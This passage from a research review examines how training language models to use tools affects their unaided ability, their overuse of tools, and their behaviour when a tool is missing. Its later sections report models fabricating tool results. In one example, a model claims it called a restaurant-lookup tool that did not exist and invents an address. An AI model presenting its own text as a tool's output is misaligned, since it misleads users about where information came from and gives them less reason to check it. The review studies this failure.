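CARL divides an attempt at the points where a tool call begins and ends:

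1. The model writes a search query or a short calculation as code, and software runs it.
2. The model reads the output and writes a short note of what matters. The software then deletes the raw output and keeps only the note.
3. The model either makes another call or writes its final answer.

A second component, the critic, estimates the probability that the final answer will be right, judging from the context at each of these points. If $V(s_k)$ is the estimate before step $k$, and $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the credit for each step is

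$$A_k = V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k), \qquad A_{\text{last}} = R - V(s_{\text{last}})$$

Suppose the critic initially estimates a 40% chance of success on a question. The model makes a good search, and the estimate rises to 70%. The model then writes a note that leaves out a date it needs, and the estimate drops to 50%. The final answer is wrong. The search earns +0.3, the note −0.2 and the answer −0.5, which add up to −0.4. A method that scored only the whole attempt would discourage the good search along with the bad note. On an easy question, where the estimate might be 98% before and after a search, the search would earn nothing.

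The critic has to predict what the model can do without tools, so the researchers trained it before the main training began. They collected 32,000 attempts by the starting model, half of which had to use tools and half of which were not allowed to. For the version with 7 billion weights, when the critic was given one question the model could answer alone and one that needed a tool, it assigned the first a higher chance of unaided success 93% of the time.

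The CARL model used tools more selectively than a model trained with the Search-R1 method of Jin and colleagues. On about 370 search questions that the starting model could answer at least once in five unaided attempts, the CARL model called a tool 38.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the Search-R1 model. The CARL model was also more accurate on these questions, at 87.0% against 77.2%. It still searched on 97.8% of the questions that the starting model had never answered unaided.

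A model's one correct answer in five attempts is sometimes a lucky guess, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller models, using only the questions that the starting model got right every time. The difference remained, with CARL calling tools on 33.5% of the questions and Search-R1 on 84.1%.

### How far CARL's unaided scores go

After training, the researchers removed the tools and compared the CARL models with their starting checkpoints, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

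| Test, without tools | 7B: start | 7B: after CARL | 3B: start | 3B: after CARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.2 | 74.3 | 65.8 | 65.5 |
| GSM8K | 91.6 | 91.4 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.7 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

No score changed by more than 0.3 points. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model's drop was about 3 questions out of 1,319. Kumar and colleagues conclude that teaching tool use with separate credit for each step does not create tool dependence.

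The scores rule out the kind of general damage that the two fine-tuning studies found, but they are weak evidence for that broader conclusion. The training data included GSM8K problems, and the trained model with 7 billion weights used its calculator only about once in every 25 of them, so it probably spent much of its training practising the skill that the test measures. The test would have been much harder for a model that had sent every GSM8K sum to a calculator during training.

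The other two tests have little to do with the skills the model learned to delegate to its tools. Most of the training questions came from two sets that require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the model learned to search for these facts. If CARL weakened anything, it was most likely the model's ability to recall such facts without a search. The researchers measured how well the starting models answered their benchmark questions without tools (an average of 36% for the larger model and 28% for the smaller), but published no matching score for the CARL models. They also tested what happens when a search returns useless text, but that measures how well a model copes with a bad tool.

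The published comparison also leaves out the rival methods. If the Search-R1 models kept their MMLU and GSM8K scores too, CARL's division of credit would not explain why its models did. Other features of the training could explain the result, such as the learning rate of one millionth, which sets how far each update moves the weights, or the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The experiments that varied the credit method measured scores only with tools available. In one of these, crediting each step with the final outcome instead of its own contribution lowered the smaller model's average across five benchmarks from 48.0 to 40.9. That is good evidence for CARL as a way to teach tool use, but it doesn't show whether unaided ability changed.

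### Vision models with a matched control

The cleanest comparison comes from models that work with images. In crop-and-zoom training, a model can ask software to cut out part of a picture and enlarge it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* compares this training with a control given the same 200 steps of reinforcement learning without the tool. For each of two starting models, the researchers tested both versions without tools at 21 checkpoints. The control's accuracy closely tracked the tool-trained model's, so training with the tool caused almost no loss of unaided ability.

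This is the control that the mathematics experiments lacked, but the result may not carry over to calculators, because a calculator returns an answer, while a model still has to work out what an enlarged picture shows. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) reports that, in recent work on these models, most of the improvement came from better unaided ability, and the enlarged pictures often had little influence on the final answer. Such a model gets plenty of unaided practice even while it calls the tool.

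*Tool-to-Self* found that ordinary tool training improves unaided vision only as an unreliable side effect, so it trained a model specifically to work without the tool. Across 13 benchmarks, the model beat most methods that call tools and needed much less computation to answer. The paper also notes that this training cannot help when the model's internal encoding of the whole picture has lost the detail that a zoom would reveal, such as the small print on a sign.

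### Withdrawing the tool during training

Tools can also serve as a temporary aid. In reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers, a weak model may get so few answers right that it has almost nothing to learn from. A calculator would let it succeed early on, and the training would reinforce its choice of which sums to do. The developer could then withdraw the calculator gradually, so that the model had to do more and more of the sums itself. One simple schedule makes the tool available in a share of attempts

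$$p(t) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where $t$ is the training step and $T$ is the step at which the tool disappears for good. If $T$ comes two thirds of the way through training, the model spends the last third working alone.

*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) offers some indirect support from another vision model. Its baseline agent used a zoom tool in about 20% of its early attempts and later stopped using it without being instructed to. A second agent, trained without access to the tool, reached 58.1%, 1.1 points below the baseline. The researchers suggest that the early tool use worked as scaffolding and gave the model a wider range of attempts to learn from. That is possible, but a 1.1-point difference could also come from the random seed. The experiment also didn't test a schedule for withdrawing the tool, because the baseline agent stopped using it on its own.

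Gradual withdrawal also can't teach a model to do something that is beyond it without tools, such as the calculations with thousands of exact steps that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. It may not restore abilities that an earlier stage of fine-tuning overwrote, because it only affects training from then on. A model that spends the last part of its training without a tool gets less practice using it. Cheng and colleagues instead gave the model each problem both with and without the interpreter. This keeps up both kinds of practice until the end of training, so it is probably the safer choice when users will usually have the tool.

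### Data, step size and reward

The language-model experiments differ in what the models practised, how far each update could move the weights, and what was rewarded. The changes below are in points relative to the starting checkpoint. They come from different tests, so only their broad patterns can be compared.

| Experiment | Practice without tools | Learning rate | Change in unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|
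| Cheng and colleagues, 4B, tool-using solutions only | None | 0.00001 | −20.2 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 4B, mixed solutions | Some of the solutions | 0.00001 | −5.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 4B, after reinforcement learning | One of two versions of each problem | 0.000001 | +4.2 |
| Shemla and colleagues, Gemma | None | 0.0002 | −17 |
| Shemla and colleagues, Qwen3 | None | 0.0002 | −29 |
| Kumar and colleagues, 7B | Whenever the model skipped the tool | 0.000001 | −0.2 to +0.1 |

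The data mix is the best-supported explanation, because one experiment changed it and kept the rest of the training nearly the same. Adding written solutions recovered about 15 points for the same starting model. The other rows also fit this explanation, since the large losses occurred in models that had no practice without tools.

The learning rates fit the pattern almost as well, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. A higher rate changes the weights more and is more likely to damage something, but the number of updates also matters. With the type of optimiser that Kumar and colleagues used, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so their 40,000 updates at a rate of one millionth could move a weight by about 0.04 in total. The 436 updates in the QLoRA study, at a rate 200 times higher, could move one by at most about 0.09, and probably half that because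 the rate declined during training. The comparison is crude because QLoRA trains an adapter instead of the weights themselves, but it suggests that CARL's low learning rate alone did not protect its model. Fine-tuning one model on the same examples at several learning rates would settle the question.

The type of reward seems to matter less. Cheng and colleagues' models improved without tools even though they were rewarded only for the final answer, a kind of reward that Kumar and colleagues criticise. The crop-and-zoom models also kept pace with their control when rewarded only for the outcome. Separate credit for each step is therefore not necessary to preserve unaided ability.

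Reward could still matter where the training data includes no tool-free versions of the problems, because the model then practises alone only when it chooses to skip the tool, and the reward affects that choice. On questions that their starting model could sometimes answer alone, the CARL model skipped the tool about 61% of the time and the Search-R1 model about 17%, so CARL probably gave its model much more practice at recall. It is still unknown whether that practice preserved any ability to recall answers unaided. This would be easy to test, since both models already exist and would only need to be run on the search questions with the search engine and its description removed.

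## Abilities the model has but hands to a tool anyway

The CARL model skipped the search engine on most of the questions its starting model could sometimes answer alone. Many other tool-trained models call a tool for things they answer correctly without one, which researchers call tool overuse. These models can still answer unaided because their weights hold what they need. But overuse wastes time, sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and might lead to a loss of ability if training continues.

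### How common needless calls are

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, measured overuse by testing models on GSM8K twice, once without tools and once with tools that the model could use or ignore. If $\alpha$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly without tools, and $\beta$ is the share of those on which it calls a tool when it can, the overuse rate is

$$O = \alpha \cdot \beta$$

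The overuse rate was over 50% for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. That model answered about 82% of the questions alone, so it must have called a tool on more than 60% of those questions. $\beta$ is a better measure of habit than $\alpha$, because if a model gets better at arithmetic but calls tools as readily as before, both $\alpha$ and the overuse rate rise.

Telling a model to avoid unnecessary tool calls doesn't work well. Qian and colleagues gave two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, 50 questions they could answer without tools, and instructed them to use tools only when necessary. Both still made needless calls and took about ten times as long as the underlying GPT model alone. XAgent saved its results to files for no reason, and AgentGPT called a code-writing tool after it had already produced an answer. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B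 made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Prompts that discouraged tool use reduced the number of calls, but they did so even on hard tasks where the model needed the tool.

### Why training rewards needless calls

Most researchers who train models to use tools rely on an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with each other. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the attempt's credit is

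$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose a model attempts a sum eight times. All four attempts that use the calculator are right, but only two of the four without it are. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.75. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The attempts with a call then total +2.3, and those without one total −2.3. Training therefore makes calls more likely, even though the model twice got the sum right on its own.

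If all eight attempts are right, each one scores zero no matter how many tool calls it made, so training does not discourage unnecessary calls. A model that learns to call a tool on harder questions can start calling it on easy ones too, without ever being corrected.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, put the same point as a condition for when a call pays. Let $\Delta P$ be the amount by which a tool raises the chance of a right answer, $\Delta C$ the extra cost of using it, $\mathcal{R}$ the reward for a right answer and $\lambda$ the weight that training gives to cost. Calling the tool is the better choice when

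$$\Delta P > \frac{\lambda}{\mathcal{R}}\,\Delta C$$

When the reward depends only on the final answer, $\lambda$ is zero, so any gain in accuracy justifies a call. But this can't explain calls that lower accuracy, where $\Delta P$ is negative. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models make those calls because they underestimate what they can do alone and trust tools too much.

They also trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 with the method that Feng and colleagues used in *ReTool*. On AIME problems, the 7-billion-weight model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. The extra calls may have been useful, since the AIME is hard and the training also raised accuracy a great deal. To test this, the researchers continued training with a small penalty of 0.05 per call on right answers. In the final tests, calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem while average accuracy over three sets of problems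 fell by only 1.1 points, so most of the calls had contributed very little.

Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, found that tool use also grew in a model that learned to search. They grouped the questions that Qwen3-4B answered correctly at training step 20 by whether it had used no searches, one or two, and checked them again at step 240. The number of searches had grown in all three groups. Some answers were still right but took more searches, and others had become wrong after the search engine returned irrelevant text.

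### Tool use compared with unaided ability

Zeng and colleagues tested 16 models on GSM8K, with and without a Python interpreter. They called a question easy for a model if the model answered it correctly in at least half of eight attempts without the interpreter. When given the interpreter, the models called it an average of 0.93 times per easy question. The table gives the averages for three groups of models.

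| Models | Calls per easy question | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial and similar models | 0.53 | 93.2 | 86.4 |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools | 1.42 | 93.2 | 89.9 |
| Other openly released models | 0.86 | 95.8 | 81.3 |

Having the interpreter lowered accuracy by 3.29 to 14.48 points, depending on the group of models. The largest drop comes mostly from two Llama models, which lost 28 and 49 points. They also did worse with the interpreter on hard questions, so they were probably bad at using it. The four Qwen models in the same group lost 2.5 points on average.

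The method probably exaggerates these drops, because it seems to use the same eight unaided attempts both to choose the easy questions and to score them. Suppose a model has exactly a 50% chance of solving each question. A question counts as easy if the model gets at least four of the eight attempts right, and the model's average score on such questions will be about 61%. A second set of unaided attempts would average about 50%, so accuracy would appear to drop even without the tool. Combining the easy and hard questions removes this problem. Across all of GSM8K, the interpreter still lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 3.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so part of the effect is real.

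The needless calls may not be the cause, though. GPT-5.2 called the interpreter only 0.10 times per easy question and still lost 4.3 points. It therefore used the tool on at most 10% of the questions, and more than 40% of those would have had to go from right to wrong to account for the drop. Some of the drop probably comes from the description of the tool in the prompt, which also lowered scores in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

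Some of the scores also look wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 got about 36% on GSM8K without tools, while Codex, a much weaker model, got 65.6% in 2022, most likely because the scoring marked many of Haiku's correct answers wrong. Qwen3-8B makes 0.56 calls per easy GSM8K question in one table and 2.2 calls per GSM8K question in another. The exact sizes of these effects are therefore unreliable.

### What 1,024 attempts show

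Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's ability. If it solves a question half the time, the standard error is about 18 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues therefore had several models attempt each question 1,024 times without tools, which cuts the error to under 2 points. They used the share of correct answers as a measure of how much the model knew and sorted the questions into bands by this score. They then ran eight attempts per question with the interpreter available to see how often the model used it in each band.

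Zeng and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how often a model solved a question alone and how many tool calls it made on that question. If models called tools only when they needed them, calls would fall as the solve rate rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it solved alone more than 90% of the time. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on questions they solved alone less than 20% of the time. The interpreter helped Qwen3-8B most on questions it solved alone between 20% and 40% of the time, and began to lower its accuracy when that rate reached about 80%.

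Zeng and colleagues call this mismatch an illusion about what the model knows. Their evidence shows that a model's tool calls don't match its ability, but not why. A model might call the interpreter to check an answer it already has, which is reasonable if checking has no downside. The experiments also covered only mathematics with a code interpreter, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may not apply to search.

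The results of a different test are harder to explain as checking. When models had only tools unrelated to the question, the strongest still called one about 20% of the time, and openly released models did so 37.5% of the time.

### Right answers with weaker reasoning

A model might also use a tool in place of reasoning that it could have done itself. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025; presented at ACL 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems, with and without the code interpreters that the models' developers provide. GPT-5 chose the problems, for which a program is useful but can't provide the whole solution. The researchers kept another 679 such problems for training.

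The comparison of reasoning used only solutions that reached the right answer. GPT-5 read a model's solution with code and its solution without code, in random order, and scored each from 0 to 5 on four kinds of error: faulty logic, unsupported assumptions, a wrong strategy, and mistakes in calculation. The solution with the lower average score was counted as the better one.

| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Comparisons won by the solution with code |
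|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |

Code raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but GPT-5 preferred the solutions written without code for five of the seven models. The paper's figure of up to 41.5% more wins for solutions without code comes from GPT-4.1 mini, where they won 58.6% of comparisons and solutions with code won 41.4%. The pattern is less consistent than the paper suggests, because the two models that gained the most accuracy from code, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, are exceptions. For Opus 4, the solutions with code won by as wide a margin as the solutions without code did for GPT-4.1 mini.

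One of the paper's examples shows what the researchers are worried about. The problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that tried starting numbers up to a limit, found three sets, and took this as strong evidence that there were no others. The answer is right, but a search that stops can't rule out larger numbers. A little algebra can. If the smallest number is $n$, the two products that are added together come to at least

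$$n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2) = 2n^2 + 6n + 2$$

and the third product is at most $(n+4)(n+5) = n^2 + 9n + 20$. The sum is always too big when $n$ is more than 6, so only six starting numbers need checking, and a program can check them. Code was a perfectly good way to solve this problem, and the only thing missing was the reason why the search could stop.

The judging is open to objection because GPT-5 chose the problems, judged the solutions and was also one of the models tested. It may prefer written derivations simply because they show more working, which may not matter to a user who only wants the answer. The researchers checked GPT-5's choice of problems against two human annotators on a sample of 40, and both agreed with 76.2% of its selections. For the pairwise comparisons, they relied on earlier work showing that language models can approximate human preferences.

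The other measures have problems too. Solutions missed an average of 46.2% of the steps in a reference solution without code and 48.8% with it, but the researchers acknowledge that a solution that takes a different valid route will also miss steps. A scoring model trained on written mathematical steps gave solutions an average of 76.7% without code and 71.1% with it. But it rated GPT-5's unaided solutions at 57.5% and GPT-4.1 mini's at 93.0%, although GPT-5 solves more than twice as many problems, so the scoring model doesn't seem to be a reliable judge of reasoning.

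Solutions with more tool calls did worse in the comparisons, and the researchers take this as evidence that heavier tool use weakens reasoning. But models may make more calls on harder problems, where any solution is more likely to have gaps. The researchers also read 70 solutions themselves, ten per model, picked because the automatic measures rated them as the most suspect. Even in this sample, they found tool output standing in for reasoning in only 54.3% of solutions.

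Even if the judge is reliable, these results don't show a loss of ability, because each model had the same weights with and without code. Adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to treat code results as hints and derive the solution mathematically was enough to change its solutions. GPT-5 preferred the new solutions to the ordinary ones with code 52.7% of the time. Accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, erasing most of the gain from code.

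### Teaching a model to skip needless calls

Qian and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to reduce unnecessary tool calls. They wrote questions that mix easy and hard parts, and had GPT-4o break each one into steps, mark which steps needed a tool, and explain why in a sentence. Then they fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on the results. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B went from 2.53 tool calls per question to 0.76, and its accuracy stayed about the same (83.2% before, 83.4% after). The weakness is that GPT-4o and the source data decided which steps were hard, and every model got the same labels, though a step that a 70-billion-parameter model can do alone may be too hard for one with 7 billion.

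Reinforcement learning can adapt to the model. OTC, another method from 2025, gives a model less reward for a right answer if it used more tool calls than necessary. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), OTC sets the necessary number for each question at the fewest calls used in any right attempt. If five attempts are right, with one, two, two, three and four calls, the target is one. This is a weakness because the target depends on what the model already does. If the model starts making at least three calls in every attempt, the target becomes at least three.

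Chen and colleagues tested OTC on Qwen3-4B against Jin and colleagues' Search-R1, which does not penalize searching. On questions that need one fact, OTC cut searches from 1.41 to 1.02 per question, and accuracy hardly changed. On questions that combine several facts, it cut searches from 3.16 to 2.06, but accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. Chen and colleagues were promoting a method that competes with OTC, so someone else should repeat the test, but the result makes sense because a penalty on every call also discourages useful calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned what they are useful for.

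Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, tried to avoid this by penalising calls only in right answers to easy problems. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and its difficulty $\phi$ is the share of attempts that fail. If an attempt makes $N$ calls out of a maximum of $N_{\max}$, the penalty is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \begin{cases} -\lambda \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N_{\max}}\right) & \text{if the answer is right and } \phi < 0.8 \\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

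With a maximum of four calls, the sine is 0.38 for one call, 0.71 for two, 0.92 for three and 1 for four. The first call adds the most to the penalty, so the incentive is strongest for using no tools. Wrong answers get no penalty, so that the model doesn't give up on a tool when it is struggling.

With the threshold of 0.8, a problem counts as easy if the model gets only four of 16 attempts right. The model also has its tools during these attempts, so a problem that it always solves with the interpreter and never solves alone would count as easy, and the model would receive a penalty for calls that it needed.

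Simply adding this penalty to the reward caused another problem. When all 16 attempts are right, the number of calls is the only thing that separates them, so GRPO gives negative credit to right answers that made more calls than average. Fang and Sun found that this could wreck the training. Their solution is to calculate credit for correctness and credit for efficiency separately, and to limit the second to a fraction of the first:

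$$A = A_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \beta \cdot \text{clip}\big(A_{\text{eff}},\; -\delta|A_{\text{acc}}| - \eta,\; \delta|A_{\text{acc}}| + \eta\big)$$

$r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the paper's settings of $\beta = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.99$, a right answer keeps at least about 11% of its credit for correctness, minus a small amount set by $\eta$. If every attempt is right, $A_{\text{acc}}$ is zero, and $\eta$ keeps the effect of efficiency small.

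They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one with this method and one with ordinary GRPO. Both could use a code interpreter.

| Test | Accuracy: ordinary training | Accuracy: AdaTIR | Calls: ordinary training | Calls: AdaTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.0 | 92.8 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| AMC 2023 | 74.7 | 72.3 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.8 | 37.1 | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.1 | 27.3 | 2.01 | 1.57 |

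The AdaTIR model called the interpreter about once for every 50 GSM8K problems and was slightly more accurate than the model that used it almost every time. It also made fewer calls on the harder tests, but the reduction was much smaller, as intended. For search, the method reduced calls only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question, perhaps because most of those questions require looking something up.

Fang and Sun also compared the two versions with the interpreter disabled. The AdaTIR model scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024, and they conclude that it had absorbed the reasoning into its weights. But both versions were trained with tools. The comparison shows that AdaTIR led to a better unaided score than ordinary tool training, though both versions might have scored lower than a control without tool training.

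The method of disabling the tool could also account for some of the gap. The model could still try to call the interpreter, but it received a message that it had used up its budget and should continue reasoning. A model that calls the interpreter often will waste more of its limited space on refused calls. The gap is also only about 23 of 480 attempts, on 30 problems, from one training run each.

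The GSM8K score is better evidence about loss, because a model that makes almost no tool calls is working nearly unaided. The AdaTIR model scored 92.8%. Kumar and colleagues measured a Qwen2.5 model of the same size at 91.6%, and by that baseline AdaTIR preserved the model's school arithmetic and may not have improved it much. Fang and Sun give the starting model's unaided score as only 61.9%, probably because of a difference in prompts or scoring.

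Chen and colleagues measure more directly whether the model needs search. During training, their model attempts every question both with and without it. If an unaided attempt is right, training makes that answer more likely. If only the attempts with search succeed, training reinforces the one with the fewest searches. On Qwen3-4B, this raised average accuracy by 1.85 points over ordinary reinforcement learning and cut searches by 18%. One lucky guess is enough for a question to count as something the model knows, but the method separates what the model can do alone from what it can do with a tool, while AdaTIR's measure of difficulty mixes the two. It also gives the model regular practice at answering unaided, which seemed to matter most in the experiments on tool training and reasoning.

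### When unused ability becomes lost ability

Unlike a person, a finished model does not lose abilities by overusing tools, because its weights are fixed. An unused ability can fade only if training continues.

Overuse makes this more likely, because GRPO can reinforce an unaided answer only if the model produces one. If a model calls a tool in 90% of its attempts, a group of 16 will contain no unaided attempt about 19% of the time. At 98%, the share of answers containing code that Feng and colleagues reported, this happens 72% of the time. With less practice, the model's unaided answers could also get worse, so attempts with a call would do better by comparison and training would push the model further towards the tool.

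Figures from Zeng and colleagues allow a rough check. The table compares the unaided scores they measured for their ReTool models and for the Qwen2.5 models these started from. The GSM8K scores combine their results for easy and hard questions.

| Model | GSM8K, no tools | AIME problems solved in at least half of attempts, no tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (start) | 91.6 | 9 of 60 |
| ReTool-7B | 85.8 | 1 of 60 |
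| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (start) | 95.4 | 11 of 60 |
| ReTool-32B | 94.9 | 10 of 60 |

The smaller model scored 5.8 points lower on GSM8K than its starting checkpoint and lost most of its ability to solve AIME problems reliably, while the larger one lost almost nothing. We would expect this if the smaller model had handed more of its work to the tool and lost ability through disuse. But the evidence is weak. The paper gives ReTool-7B an average of 56.93% on its one easy AIME problem, which isn't a possible score for eight attempts, so something in the data is wrong. The model may also have kept writing programs that nobody ran, as the fine-tuned Qwen3 model did.

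A model's accuracy can fall after tool training for reasons unrelated to the tool. As a baseline, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on written solutions to mathematics problems, without any tools, and its accuracy dropped from 53% to 41%. If the training data had included a calculator, someone comparing only accuracy before and after training would have blamed a drop like that on disuse.

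To detect the loss of an ability, a researcher has to measure it repeatedly during training and do the same for a control. The crop-and-zoom study did this for vision models, but the studies of overuse mostly tracked tool calls and accuracy with the tool available. Chen and colleagues came close to the right experiment. Their method has the model attempt questions without the tool at every step of training, and they report that the set of questions it can answer alone changes during training. But the method also trains on those attempts, so it interferes with the process a researcher would want to observe.

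Researchers could also run the same unaided attempts during ordinary tool training, recording the results but never using them to update the model. If disuse causes loss, the unaided score should fall below the control's some time after the model starts relying mostly on tool calls, and it should fall most on the kinds of question the model stopped answering alone. If it falls equally on all kinds, the cause is probably general forgetting, and reducing the number of calls wouldn't help.

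## What models do when a tool is missing

When a tool is missing, a good response depends on how the model learns this and whether it can do the task alone. For example, a model can work out 347 × 28 without a tool, but not the current time.

| Situation | Good response to 347 × 28 | Good response to "What time is it?" |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states that there is no tool | Do the sum in writing | Tell the user it can't check |
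| The model expects a tool, but the prompt offers none | Mention that there is no calculator, then do the sum | Tell the user there is no clock to consult |
| A call returns an error | Try again or try another tool, then do the sum and mention the failure | Report the error |

Most of the unaided scores in earlier sections come from prompts that ruled out tools or never mentioned them, so the worst outcome was a wrong answer. When a model acts as if it has a tool, or a tool call fails, it can also produce a fabricated tool result, which is text it writes itself but presents as the tool's output. This is more harmful than an ordinary mistake, because a user who thinks a search engine supplied an address has less reason to check it.

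### Requests for a tool that isn't there

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a test around 296 tools for tasks such as web search, transport and banking. ChatGPT-4o wrote two questions for each tool, and human reviewers removed any that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge. When the right tool was missing, the only good response was to tell the user that the tool was unavailable.

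In the no-tool test, the user asks the model to use a tool by name, but the prompt provides none. In one example, the user asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool called get_restaurant_address. The model replied that it had used the tool and that the address was 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA. In the irrelevant-tool test, the user describes a need without naming a tool, and the prompt provides one that can't help, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

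Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses. A response failed if it treated the missing tool as real, called the irrelevant tool, or simply answered the question. The last rule makes sense, since any answer had to be made up, but the failure rates therefore include plain guesses as well as fabricated tool results.

### How training changes the failure rate

Yin and colleagues first reproduced ReCall, a reinforcement learning method that teaches a model to alternate between reasoning and tool calls. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that each need several tools, and tested a checkpoint every 100 steps. The model got steadily better at the tasks but also failed both tests more and more often.

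The failure rates still rose when the model was trained on the school word problems in GSM8K, with no tools involved. They rose as the model got better at mathematics, so practice with tools can't be the whole cause. The model may have learned to give a definite answer to everything, which usually works in mathematics but counts as a failure when it is asked for a restaurant's address and has no tool to look it up.

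To separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning, they trained two versions of the model on SynTool with the same data, reward and settings. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call, as ReCall normally requires, and the other called tools directly. The table gives failure rates in percent and the average reward on SynTool tasks that the model had not trained on. The last two rows show attempts to repair the reasoning version.

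| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No tool | Irrelevant tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus an instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Training without the reasoning step raised the failure rates by 7 to 9 points, an increase small enough that chance could explain part of it. Training with the step raised them by 45 to 55 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase has more to do with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general.

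However, the two versions also differ in how much they learned. The reward rose by 0.23 with reasoning and by only 0.06 without it. The reasoning version gained about four times as much reward, but its failure rate on the no-tool test rose about eight times as much, so the amount of learning could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. A fairer comparison would match the two versions at the same reward, which should be possible with the checkpoints saved during training.

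### Reasoning in other models

Yin and colleagues also compared eight pairs of existing models in which one version reasons more than the other before answering. Two of the versions that reason more were trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. The Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion weights have a thinking mode that users can switch on and off. Each cell gives the failure rate with less reasoning, then with more.

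| Model pair | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original and distilled | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original and distilled | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct and thinking versions | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct and thinking versions | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
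| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2, instruct and thinking versions | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

All 16 comparisons go in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to chance, but some of the differences are tiny. Kimi K2's no-tool rates amount to about 3 failures out of 296 without extended reasoning and 13 with it.

Switching the thinking mode on or off leaves the weights unchanged, so it is the cleanest test of the effect of reasoning before an answer. On the no-tool test, it changed scores by only 1 to 4 points. The much larger jumps in the distilled models therefore probably come from changes to the weights during training rather than from the reasoning.

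The irrelevant-tool results are harder to interpret because of the prompts. The no-tool test gave every model the same neutral sentence, while the irrelevant-tool test told models to call functions if needed. Reasoning models got a slightly different version that told them to think first and then make calls. Still, even the best models failed the irrelevant-tool test on at least 15% of questions, which fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that leading models called unrelated tools about 20% of the time.

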